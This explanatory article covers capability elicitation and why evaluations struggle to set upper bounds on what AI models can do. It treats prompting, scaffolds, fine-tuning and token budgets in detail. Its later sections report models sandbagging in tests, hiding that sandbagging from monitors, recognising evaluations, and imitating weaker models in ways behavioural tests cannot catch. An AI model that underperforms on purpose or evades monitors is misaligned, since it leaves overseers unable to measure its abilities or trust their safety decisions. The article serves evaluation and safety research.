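# When a fine-tuning or prompting result sets an upper bound on what an AI model can do

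## What it takes to show that a model cannot do something

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as answer biology questions, repair software or find a security hole in a program. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and governments and outside laboratories run them too. They often hope to find that the model cannot yet help a beginner make a weapon, or cannot yet break into a well-defended network. Such a finding is an upper bound, a level that the model's performance does not exceed. It is much harder to establish than a positive result, because solving a problem shows that the model can do it, while a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers asked in the wrong way.

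This difficulty became public in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that internal tests and expert assessments of Astra, an unreleased model, had led the company to conclude that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". This means that OpenAI lacked the evidence to set an upper bound below its critical level, not that it had seen the model do everything that level describes.

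### The means of getting more out of a model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it piece by piece. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues the text. An evaluator who wants better performance from a trained model can change the input text, build software around the model, or train it further. Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out the best performance a model can give on a task. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* counts everything from carefully crafted prompts to external tools as elicitation, and explains that good elicitation keeps evaluators from underestimating what a model can do.

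Prompting changes the model's input but not its weights. The prompt may be a question alone, a question with an instruction to reason step by step, or a question preceded by several worked examples. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory or multiple attempts. For programming tasks, a scaffold might run the model's code and return any error messages so that the model can correct its mistakes.

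Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, called demonstrations, written by people or another model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, a grader scores them (for example, by running code against a set of tests), and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. SFT therefore needs a person or model that can do the task. RL doesn't, but it needs a way to recognise a good result, and the model must sometimes produce one, because training can only reinforce attempts that the model makes.

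In each step of both kinds of training, the software runs the model on a few examples, works out which way to shift each weight to make the output slightly better, and shifts it. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. If the rate is too low, the model hardly changes, and if it is too high, training can damage abilities the model already had. An epoch is one pass through all the training data, and many runs last several epochs. Some choices in training are random, such as the order of the examples. The seed is the number that fixes these choices, and two runs that differ only in the seed can end with different weights and scores.

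LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. For example, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA at rank 16 leaves those weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product is added to the original matrix. Together the two hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original. This matters for upper bounds because the lower cost means more people can afford to train a published model.

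### Exhibiting a capability and possessing one

Setting an upper bound on what a model can do requires a definition of "can do". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a philosophical account from Harding and Sharadin, on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The quotation marks signal caution, because nobody can see from outside whether a language model is attempting a task. A wrong answer from a model that is not attempting the task looks the same as one from a model that cannot do it.

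Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) give a more workable account in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They call it informal and know of no rigorous one. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs that represent the task. It *possesses* the capability if it does so for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself provide the capability. Their example is translating single words from French to English. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, since the model then only has to look the words up.

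If a prompt that would bring the capability out exists, but a given party does not know of one, Greenblatt and colleagues call the capability hidden from that party. The same skill can thus be hidden from the developer and familiar to a stranger who happened on the right wording. (Their experiments use password-locked models, which they trained to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password.)

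Evaluators can observe what a model does with the prompts they try, but the model has a capability if any prompt would elicit it. Finding one such prompt proves that the capability exists. Failing with a thousand prompts doesn't rule it out because, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, a hard-to-find prompt might still lead to higher performance.

The word "reasonable" makes the definition imprecise. A prompt might only ask the model to imitate a translator, or it might supply a whole dictionary. Ten worked examples, a page of grammar, or a plan drawn up by someone else fall somewhere in between, and there is no natural place to draw the line. Training blurs the line further, because training on fifty thousand word pairs more or less writes the dictionary into the weights. An evaluator who has to make a decision can avoid much of this problem by specifying which aids count instead of asking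 what ability the model has in itself.

### Lower bounds come free, upper bounds need an argument

Let $S$ be the set of permitted methods. Each member of $S$ is a complete recipe: this much training on these data, this prompt, this scaffold, this many attempts. Write $s(m)$ for the score that the model would average under method $m$ if the test could go on for ever. The model's capability relative to $S$ is the highest score that any permitted method can reach:

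$$C_S = \max_{m \in S} s(m).$$

In practice evaluators try a few of these methods, $m_1, \dots, m_k$, and the best of them scores $B = \max_i s(m_i)$. Every method they tried belongs to $S$, so

$$B \le C_S.$$

That is the lower bound, and it holds however clumsy the search was.

Evaluators can only estimate the true average $s(m)$ from a finite number of test items, so their scores have sampling error. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, and the true average could easily be 55% or 65%. Choosing the highest of many such scores also biases the estimate upward, because methods that got lucky are more likely to be chosen. Evaluators can correct this bias by scoring the chosen method once more on a held-out set of items that played no part in training or in the choice of prompts and settings.

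For the upper bound, write

$$C_S = B + g, \qquad g \ge 0,$$

where $g$ is whatever the search missed. An evaluator who claims that $C_S \le U$ is claiming that $g \le U - B$, and none of the scores in the log measures $g$. Support for the claim has to come from elsewhere. The evaluator can run a positive control, which means applying the same elicitation procedure to a model known to have the capability and checking that the procedure finds it. Or the evaluator can show that quite different methods level off at the same score and that more money and time bring no further gain. Neither amounts to proof. A plateau may be the model's ceiling, or it may be a blind spot that all the methods share.

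The value of $g$ can be large, as a cybersecurity case cited in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) shows. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a type of memory error. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with multiple attempts. If $S$ allows that scaffold and those attempts, the first search missed 95 percentage points. A published score can therefore be far below the maximum. The example is weaker evidence of how much a careful search would miss, since the size of the jump depends on how little the first evaluators had tried.

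Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds at all within the current paradigm, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether their elicitation is near optimal. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, says it is widely accepted that tests set only lower bounds on capability, and looks for a further limit in the evaluator. He describes every agent, human or machine, by the distinctions it can draw among inputs. If two inputs look the same to a model but different to its evaluator, the model has to answer both alike, and an evaluator who tries both will notice. But if the model draws every distinction the evaluator draws and some more, it can ignore the extra ones and answer like a model that cannot draw them, and nothing in its behaviour will reveal this.

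Mahran concludes that no behavioural test can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model, and that a safety case based only on behaviour has to assume that the model cooperates. The proof covers only the ability to draw distinctions, which is necessary but not sufficient for competence, and it leaves open whether a real model could compute the replies that a perfect imitation requires. Mahran also treats a prompt or scaffold around the bare model as a change of input, but a fine-tuned model as a different agent. The theorem therefore does not rule out that training removes the pretence, though the evaluator would then face a new agent with the same limited ability to detect imitation. If a model conceals nothing, the obstacle is the ordinary one of not knowing $g$.

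An evaluator can hope to defend the claim that a model does not exceed a certain level under stated methods and budgets, given a stated assumption about whether the model is hiding its abilities. A test cannot establish an unqualified limit on what the model can do.

### Why fine-tuning does not automatically bound prompting

It is tempting to think that fine-tuning closes the gap. A prompt works on fixed weights, while training can rewrite them, so surely the best trained model does at least as well as the best prompted one. Writing out the sets shows where this goes wrong. Describe each method as a pair $(t, p)$, where $t$ is the amount of training, zero included, and $p$ is the prompt together with any scaffold. Prompting covers the set

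$$P = \{(0, p)\}, \quad \text{for every permitted } p.$$

A typical fine-tuning study covers

$$F = \{(t, p_0) : t > 0\},$$

with one plain prompt $p_0$ throughout. The two sets have no member in common, and nothing in the definitions puts $C_F$ above $C_P$. If the best scaffold takes the untrained model to 45% and the fine-tuned model with a plain prompt gets 38% (the numbers are invented), then 38% is no ceiling on anything that a user could do.

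The ordering holds once the permitted set takes in both:

$$J = \{(t, p) : t \ge 0\}.$$

Zero training steps with the best prompt is now one of the candidates, so $C_J \ge C_P$ by definition. This inequality holds for the true maxima, but not necessarily for the best scores an evaluator finds. A search nominally over $J$ that never tries a good prompt on the untrained model leaves out part of $J$. An evaluator has to test both the untrained model with a good prompt and the fine-tuned model, and ideally also the fine-tuned model with the good prompt.

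The gap also has practical causes. Greenblatt and colleagues note that SFT may fail to generalise from the demonstrations, or may need more of them than the evaluator has, and that RL may never explore the good behaviour. They add that fine-tuning does not help to estimate what tools or scaffolds would contribute, or what a very large training run could teach. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Joshua Clymer raises the possibility that a model does worse when it imitates human demonstrations than when it follows an inhuman strategy that suits it better, in which case the training itself would lower the score. Prompting can also understate what a model can do. In the cybersecurity case, the whole rise from 5% to 71% took place with the same underlying model.

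Fine-tuning is still useful, and developers turned to it because prompting alone often fails to bring out abilities that a model has. But it is a mistake to treat the result of either method as a limit on what the other can bring out.

### The claim depends on whose use it covers

Since the bound is relative to $S$, it is sensible to choose $S$ by considering who will use the model and how. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes this approach. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix as requiring companies that sign the code to minimise under-elicitation and to match their elicitation to both the capabilities of potential misusers and the context in which the developer expects people to use the model.

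If every method in $S$ also belongs to a wider set $S'$, then $C_S \le C_{S'}$. An upper bound for the wider set is therefore also an upper bound for the narrower one, and a lower bound for the narrower set is also a lower bound for the wider one. The reverse inferences are not valid. For example, an upper bound on what people can do with prompts may not hold once they can also train the model. Most of the claims evaluators need to make fall into four cases.

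| Who or what is acting | What $S$ contains | Does a skill taught by training count? |
|---|---|---|
| A user who can only prompt | Prompts, and any scaffold that the user can build on top of the service | No |
| A customer with fine-tuning access | The same, plus the training runs that the developer's service allows | Yes, within the service's limits and the customer's data |
| Anyone holding the weights | Any prompt, scaffold or training that the holder can afford | Yes |
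| The deployed model acting unaided | The inputs and tools that the model meets in its deployment | No, unless the deployment itself trains the model |

An evaluator may fine-tune a model even when the question is what users can do by prompting alone. If prompting fails and a well-run training attempt fails too, that strengthens the case that no prompt will succeed. If the trained model succeeds, the result is ambiguous, because training may have uncovered a skill that some prompt could reach or may have added a new one. Telling the two apart takes separate experiments. Counting the trained score anyway is cautious, but it may overstate what these users can do. Refusals can also hide a capability, since a model that declines a dangerous request in the test may comply with a cleverer wording. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore calls for tests on a version of the model with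 a negligible rate of safety-based refusals, using the highest-capability system settings and the best scaffolds available at the time.

If customers can fine-tune a model, a claim about what it cannot do must also cover skills they could teach it. The claim then depends on the data the evaluator used. A firm with years of specialist records may be able to teach the model something that an evaluator with a few hundred demonstrations could not, so a bound from the smaller dataset does not cover that firm. Greenblatt and colleagues say explicitly that their definition of possessing a capability covers what somebody could exploit by misusing a prompting service, but not what fine-tuning could easily elicit. Under OpenAI's framework, opening fine-tuning access or releasing the weights can make an earlier capability report inapplicable and so require new tests. The framework also asks evaluators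 to fine-tune the model if its weights will be released.

Among human users, those who hold a model's weights have the most ways to elicit its capabilities, and the evaluator has the smallest advantage over them. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a misuse evaluation works only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. A developer can arrange this while it keeps the weights private, because its staff can fine-tune the model or test a version without safety training and outsiders cannot. If the weights are published or leaked, attackers have essentially the same access. A bound that covers only prompting therefore also relies on the developer's security, which Barnett and Thiergart judged in 2024 to be far from robust against determined state actors.

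When a model acts unaided, no one is there to teach it, so skills that only an evaluator's training run could instil do not count, but skills it can pick up from its surroundings do. Barnett and Thiergart point to in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task using material in its input, with no change to its weights. A system that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task might learn the missing skills while working on it. They also consider this case different in kind from misuse, for which evaluators need to consider only what humans can elicit, "not the system's full potential". A misaligned system, one that pursues ends its developers did not intend, might use abilities that no evaluator elicited.

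That concession narrows the dispute over whether upper bounds are possible. Even these sceptics accept that a good enough team of evaluators could, in principle, set an upper bound on what human attackers can do with a current model, but they think today's evaluations fall well short of doing so.

### Bounding people and bounding inputs

Clymer distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. *Human-bounding elicitation* sets a limit on what a human adversary could achieve by modifying the model or interacting with it, for instance by fine-tuning it or building a scaffold. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* sets a limit on what the model might do if inputs in deployment trigger dangerous behaviour that the tests did not. Evaluators use much the same techniques for both, but they need a different argument in each case to turn a failed attempt into a bound.

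A developer cannot test a model with real terrorists or observe a deployment that has not happened, so it tests with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous as the thing it replaces. Clymer calls this stand-in a bounding adversary. When the stand-in replaces people, it is a red team, a group whose job is to get harmful results out of the model, and the argument compares the two groups' labour and skill. Clymer imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber all lone-wolf terrorists combined and would each probably be more skilled. If the contractors fail to get harmful results, the terrorists probably will too.

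The comparison is harder to make against stronger opponents. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators can match a nation state, and even estimating its abilities is hard because the relevant information is classified. This is less worrying while models do not greatly exceed human skill, they suggest, because a state may find it easier to pursue its goals directly than to spend heavily on elicitation. That no longer holds once a model offers something new, or the same thing at much lower cost.

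To show that an untrusted model cannot do something, a developer can test a stand-in, which is a model prepared to represent, conservatively, how the untrusted model might behave in deployment if it had been sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) in the evaluation. To argue that the stand-in is good enough, the developer lists the reasons a model might score below its ability and asks whether training would have removed each one. The model might be sandbagging. It might be averse to harmful tasks, and this aversion may linger even in a helpful-only model, which is trained to comply with requests and gets no refusal training. It may also have learned to answer as a human would when it could do better.

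Clymer argues that an aversion to harm will probably appear on many tasks, including some in the helpful-only training, which will therefore tend to remove it. Sandbagging could be confined to a few strategically important tasks, including the evaluation, in which case this training would not correct it. The developer then needs either separate evidence that the model is not sandbagging, or fine-tuning on the dangerous capability itself. The argument from fine-tuning assumes that a model that would underperform on the test would also underperform on the training tasks, and that the training signal would penalise it for doing so. Clymer does not claim that these assumptions hold in general. He calls how well elicitation works "a messy empirical question".

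Whether a taught skill counts also depends on the kind of estimate. If people can train the model, a human-bounding estimate should include any skill they could teach it. In a generalization-bounding estimate, the same skill is an artefact of the test unless something in the deployment could supply it.

### From a proxy task to the real one

Even if the evaluator has found something close to the true maximum for the right set of methods, it is a maximum on the test, and few tests consist of the dangerous task itself. Clymer defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on what a given model, deployed in a given way, would score on a chosen risk metric. The developer specifies the metric, constructs a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one or includes easier components of it, elicits the model's best performance on the proxy, and extrapolates to the original metric.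 The inequality $C_S \le U$ applies only to the elicitation step, so the extrapolation needs a separate argument.

That argument is easiest when the proxy is a necessary part of the real task. If no attack can succeed without a certain step, and the model cannot perform that step, then it cannot perform the attack. Success on the proxy does not show that the model can perform the attack, because it may fail at other steps. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) likewise states that some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. The weak point is the assumption that the step is necessary, since a model may be able to go around a step that every human expert takes. In-context learning may also supply an ability that the model lacked when it was tested.

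When the proxy only resembles the real task, the inference is statistical and applies only to questions drawn from the same set as the test. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a system that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. We can expect it to score about 60% on further questions from that set, but attackers do not draw their tasks from it. The system may do considerably better on real tasks, because the proxy may be too narrow or a freer setting may allow approaches that the evaluators never tried.

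*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) finds that benchmarks can overstate or understate what a model can do. Scores can be too high because benchmarks resemble the tasks that suit reinforcement learning and leave out the messiness of real work. But an agent may also fail because it stops at a policy refusal, a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out) or a broken server, none of which has to do with the ability being tested. People can clear such obstacles by hand only when there are few tasks. The paper argues for small, closely supervised tests on the grounds that a single success shows a model can do a task, even though estimating its average performance takes a large sample. This reasoning is right for a lower bound, but a handful of failures, however closely supervised, supports an upper bound only as far as those few tasks represent the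 rest.

### Deployments that change

Methods improve while the model stays the same, so $S$ grows, and $C_S$ can grow with it. A bound therefore applies only to the methods available when it was set. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* aims to approximate everything an adversary could extract from a model, but it treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* took the same position a year later.

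Clymer sees the problem as finding a proxy for conditions that keep changing. A developer's red team may be more capable than any attacker working alone, but it is unlikely to be more capable than all the world's machine-learning researchers combined. He suggests that developers forecast how much new methods will raise capabilities, and that they monitor the deployment by treating it as a series of stationary periods. In each period, the developer tests the model under fixed conditions that conservatively approximate the current ones, and it repeats the tests as scaffolds and training methods advance. New public research need not give lone attackers an advantage over the red team, because the red team can read the same papers.

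Repeated testing works only while the model's weights stay secure on the developer's servers. If a later test finds a dangerous new capability, the developer still has time to add safeguards or withdraw the model. Once the weights are released, the developer can keep testing but can't take the model back, so an upper bound on what the released model can do has to allow in advance for methods that nobody has invented yet.

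## Searching over prompts and scaffolds

The parts of $S$ that need no training are the easiest to search: the wording of the prompt, the worked examples in it, the scaffold, and how long and how often the model may try. Two published guides cover this work. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, wrote elicitation guidelines for AI agents, models that act through tools over many steps. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has standardised its own experiments with a checklist. METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", because it had not yet used them in a full evaluation. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, still refers evaluators to METR's 2024 protocol for questions such as scaffold design.

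### The order of work

The evaluator first splits the tasks into a development set, used to try out prompts and scaffolds, and a held-out set, which isn't used until the end. UK AISI's checklist adds a pilot study, a check for leaked test data and a baseline score, which is needed to measure how much the search improves performance.

Next, the evaluator varies the instructions and the worked examples. UK AISI asks its researchers to try every prompt technique that could help, including step-by-step reasoning. Prompts without worked examples are also worth trying, because a human solution may steer the model towards a way of working that suits it badly. In his essay for Redwood Research, Clymer notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, called the scoring function about eight times as often as human experts. An example written by one of those experts would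 teach the model to check its score less often.

The evaluator then adds tools and retries. METR's minimum is step-by-step reasoning, a command line whose output the model can see, and a way to handle tasks too long to fit in the model's input at once. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, METR wants the score from the best one. The evaluator also raises the inference budget, the amount of computation the model may use on a task, and reads the transcripts of failed attempts.

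Reading transcripts takes time, but a score cannot replace it. UK AISI points out that a pass rate shows how often an agent fails but not why, and that an agent that refused the task or misused a tool may still have had the ability to complete it. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* observes that the rate also doesn't show how much more the model would solve for each further unit of engineering effort. METR sorts failures into three kinds and treats each differently.

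| Kind of failure | Example | On the development set | On the held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and unrelated to ability | A bug cuts off the task instructions, or the model refuses | Fix every one | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Trade-off: easy to fix here, but the fix may hurt elsewhere | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Fix at least the five most important types | Treat as spurious, or leave what remains |
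| Real: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Make an honest attempt | Leave what remains |

Work on the development set ends when the evaluator has dealt with every major type of failure, or has dealt with the top five and still finds new ones appearing. The second condition limits the evaluator's work. A search that ends this way gives poor support to an upper bound, because more repairs might well raise the score. METR had the more modest aim of estimating what "moderate amounts of elicitation effort" could reach.

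The evaluator then runs the chosen prompt, scaffold and budget once on the held-out set. Reruns are for repairing spurious failures, and METR treats a drop in the total score after reruns as a warning sign. This asymmetry suits an upper bound, because an evaluator who is unsure whether a failure was real gives the model the benefit of the doubt. Some bugs reach published results. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and on 22 September revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, to correct for a misconfiguration.

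If the development score is much higher than the held-out score, the prompt or scaffold probably fits the development tasks too closely. METR recommends a positive control on a reference model such as GPT-4, and suggests a password-locked model as a further check. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. This declaration covers only approaches the evaluators know of, and METR concedes that another team might try a hundred strategies and find a large gain within a week. Ideally, another team then looks for such a gain.

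METR's *Autonomy evals guide* estimates that an experienced small team could do all this within a month. It also warns that the result will be too low if a fixable weakness never shows up as a specific failure that someone can repair, and too high if the evaluators dismiss real failures as spurious.

### What larger budgets have added

UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have. Its own recent experiments measured the effect of the inference budget, counted in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

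UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measured scores at increasing token budgets, whereas most evaluations report one score at a fixed budget. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on two software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. Around 8% of the institute's own narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens broke through one simulated network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

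The institute found that the computation an agent needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones evaluators most want to know about. On the narrow cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that the leading models could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 to 14 hours of human work. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a budget that was large enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

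UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks, one requiring a 32-step attack on a company and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance rose with the logarithm of the budget and did not level off in the range tested.

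The gains also required no technical sophistication from the operator. $S$ should include a clever scaffold only for users who could build or copy it, but a larger budget for anyone who can pay. An upper bound on what an agent can do therefore has to state a budget, which should be at least what the users in question could afford.

### What a plateau shows

Extra computation sometimes stops helping. On HealthBench, the scores of every model that UK AISI tested levelled off within the model's usual compute budget. The institute thinks more computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

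*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar contrast within cybersecurity. On Cybench, a set of hacking problems, success rose with spending. On BOTS v1, where the agent searches security logs to investigate an attack, the highest-scoring model cost less to run than some of its rivals. The extra spending often went to more searches after the agent had already missed the key field in the data. The study estimated the effect of a budget by replaying finished runs and cutting them off at a given cost. An agent that knew the limit in advance might behave differently.

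A plateau like this shows that more search of the same kind no longer raises the score. An agent that has missed the key field will not find it with a larger budget, but a scaffold that made it recheck its early steps might help, and the budget graph gives no evidence either way. Evidence for a ceiling is stronger when the score levels off under several very different kinds of search and the transcripts show the same real failure at the end of each.

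A curve can also be flat before it rises. On the 20-hour network, a graph of complete successes would have stayed at zero up to 30 million tokens, and an evaluator who stopped at 10 million could have mistaken that for a plateau. Counting completed steps helps avoid this mistake, because partial progress often appears long before complete success.

Partial progress also shows where a model got stuck. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment. UK AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial equipment. An evaluator could test the industrial part by starting the model past that point, much as METR allows for spurious failures.

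### One attempt or many

The success rate per attempt and the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts can be far apart. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ each time and the attempts are independent, the second figure is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred.

The formula applies to a single task and gives the wrong result when applied to an average success rate over many tasks. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) tested Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, on the hacking puzzles of NYU CTF Bench. A version fine-tuned for such puzzles solved 7.7% of them in one attempt and 9.6% in two. If the puzzles had all been equally hard for it, it would have solved almost 15% in two attempts. Most of its successes must have been on puzzles that it could solve fairly reliably, while it failed others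 both times. Evaluators therefore need to measure success in $k$ attempts directly.

Whether to measure success across many attempts or the success rate per attempt depends on whether the user can recognise a success and survive a failure. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a set of recommendations for AI companies, proposes allowing many attempts where they are relevant to the threat, such as in coding. An attacker can run a program and see whether it works. A beginner following laboratory instructions may have no way to pick out the one good answer in twenty, so the rate per attempt is a more accurate measure for them.

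People who use the model through the developer's service, with or without fine-tuning access, can retry only until the developer notices and closes their account. Someone who has the weights can retry unmonitored for as long as they have computing power. A model acting on its own might get many attempts at a problem it can work on undetected, but only one at an action that would alert people if it failed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra applies the same reasoning to safeguards. An attacker gets $n$ attempts to get unsafe help from the model, and the model passes only if it resists all of them.

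A short run of failures does not show that a persistent user would fail. Ten failures in ten attempts at a task are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 26% per attempt, and at that rate a user with twenty attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. To show with the same confidence that the user's chance of at least one success is below 10%, an evaluator needs about 28 consecutive failures for each attempt the user will make. Few evaluators can run that many attempts on every task, which is another reason to read transcripts and look for near misses.

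### The best of twenty prompts

A search over prompts also produces lucky scores. Suppose an evaluator tries twenty prompts, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and scores each on 100 items with independent errors. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05,$$

or 5 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is

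$$50 + 1.87 \times 5 \approx 59\%.$$

No prompt in this example is better than any other, and the extra 9 points are pure luck. (If all twenty prompts face the same 100 items, part of their error is shared and the inflation is smaller.)

This error makes a lower bound false if an evaluator reports that the model can reach 59%. A fresh score on the held-out set, which would come out around 50%, corrects it. For an upper bound, the same error is on the cautious side. An evaluator who takes the best observed score and adds a margin for whatever the search missed will set the ceiling about 9 points higher than the evidence requires, and the likely harm is a false alarm. But the size of this accidental excess is unrelated to $g$, and it shrinks as the test grows. With 10,000 items per prompt, it would be less than one point.

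Correcting the top prompt's score with held-out items can leave an upper bound too low. Suppose one of the twenty prompts has a true accuracy of 55% and the other nineteen have 50%. With 100 items each, the better prompt gets the highest score less than a quarter of the time. The evaluator therefore usually tests one of the weaker prompts on the held-out set, measures about 50%, and misses the prompt that reaches 55%. Someone who wants an upper bound should instead test several of the leading prompts on the held-out set and keep the highest result, accepting a little upward bias. The same arithmetic applies to choosing among training runs.

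### When prompting a helpful-only model might be enough

Much of the repair work described so far is meant to get a model to try. Clymer argues that developers can do most of this in advance by prompting a helpful-only model, if they can show that helpful-only training removes most causes of underperformance and that the rest are unlikely. The causes he lists are sandbagging, aversion to harm and imitation of humans, and he says there could be others.

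METR's catalogue of spurious failures includes models that do half the task and propose that someone else finish it, act as if a human is handling part of the work, or give up with most of their budget unused. METR traces some of these behaviors to the difference between what makes a good product and what scores well on a test. Training a model to comply with every request will not necessarily stop it from being brief.

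Helpful-only training works best against aversion to harm, provided the developer includes some dangerous tasks in it. There is less reason to think it stops a model from imitating humans. Clymer gives the example of a model asked to fool a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity. The model might write what a human would say, even though it could have worked out a better method. General training contains few tasks where imitating a human and using the model's full ability would give noticeably different results.

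The remaining concern is selective sandbagging, which this training may miss. Clymer offers three kinds of evidence that it is unlikely: the model cannot work out the strategy, its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, and it does worse on hard problems than on easy ones, as expected. He also argues that underperforming on a few tasks would produce a noticeable dip in scores, while ordinary training would tend to remove underperformance across many. Writing in early 2025, he did not think models were capable enough to sandbag selectively, and concluded that prompting a helpful-only version of such models would be enough.

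### Evaluation awareness since then

Evidence against this premise soon appeared. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, published in 2025, reported that GPT-5 would sandbag in tests to avoid losing capabilities that served a long-term goal. The result shows that the model could work out this strategy, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use, because the goals that testers wrote into the prompt strongly influenced its behaviour. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag when told to without being caught, even by monitors built to detect sandbagging.

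A model that isn't told which tasks matter also has to recognise a test before it can sandbag selectively. Developers look for this evaluation awareness in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. When OpenAI replayed its staff's past coding tasks in simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage, the rate was 41.1% at the second-highest reasoning setting reported and 50.6% at the maximum. The rise may partly reflect longer reasoning, which gives a model more room to mention a suspicion. But the larger budgets that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability may also give it more opportunity to notice the test.

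These rates count only what the model writes down. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic calls evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading significant and "not always verbalized". Its card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more verbalised awareness than in earlier models. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations, which examine how a model chooses to behave.

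A model can be aware that it is being tested without sandbagging. Most of these measurements come from alignment tests, which often contain staged temptations that a model may find easy to spot. They were also made on the released model or something close to it, and a helpful-only version might differ. Awareness also does not always make a model look safer. In a later post on measuring alignment, OpenAI reported that models that reasoned a great deal about how they were being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. But evaluators seldom disguise the purpose of a capability test. A list of multiple-choice questions about viruses looks like an exam, and it would be unwise to assume that a current model cannot tell.

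Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging directly by having a model search 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations, including some from a helpful-only version, for sandbagging or refusals. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, objects that this relies on the tested model revealing its intention in its visible reasoning at least some of the time. The Astra results strengthen that objection. When asked to follow a constraint on how it wrote its reasoning, Astra did so in 60.9% of chains of thought of around 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

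Clymer's other two kinds of evidence still count, but they are weaker than they looked. UK AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, even as the average rises. A deliberate drop on one task would be hard to distinguish from these ordinary drops. The trend also depends on the token budget. For cyber models released over the past year, it is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million.

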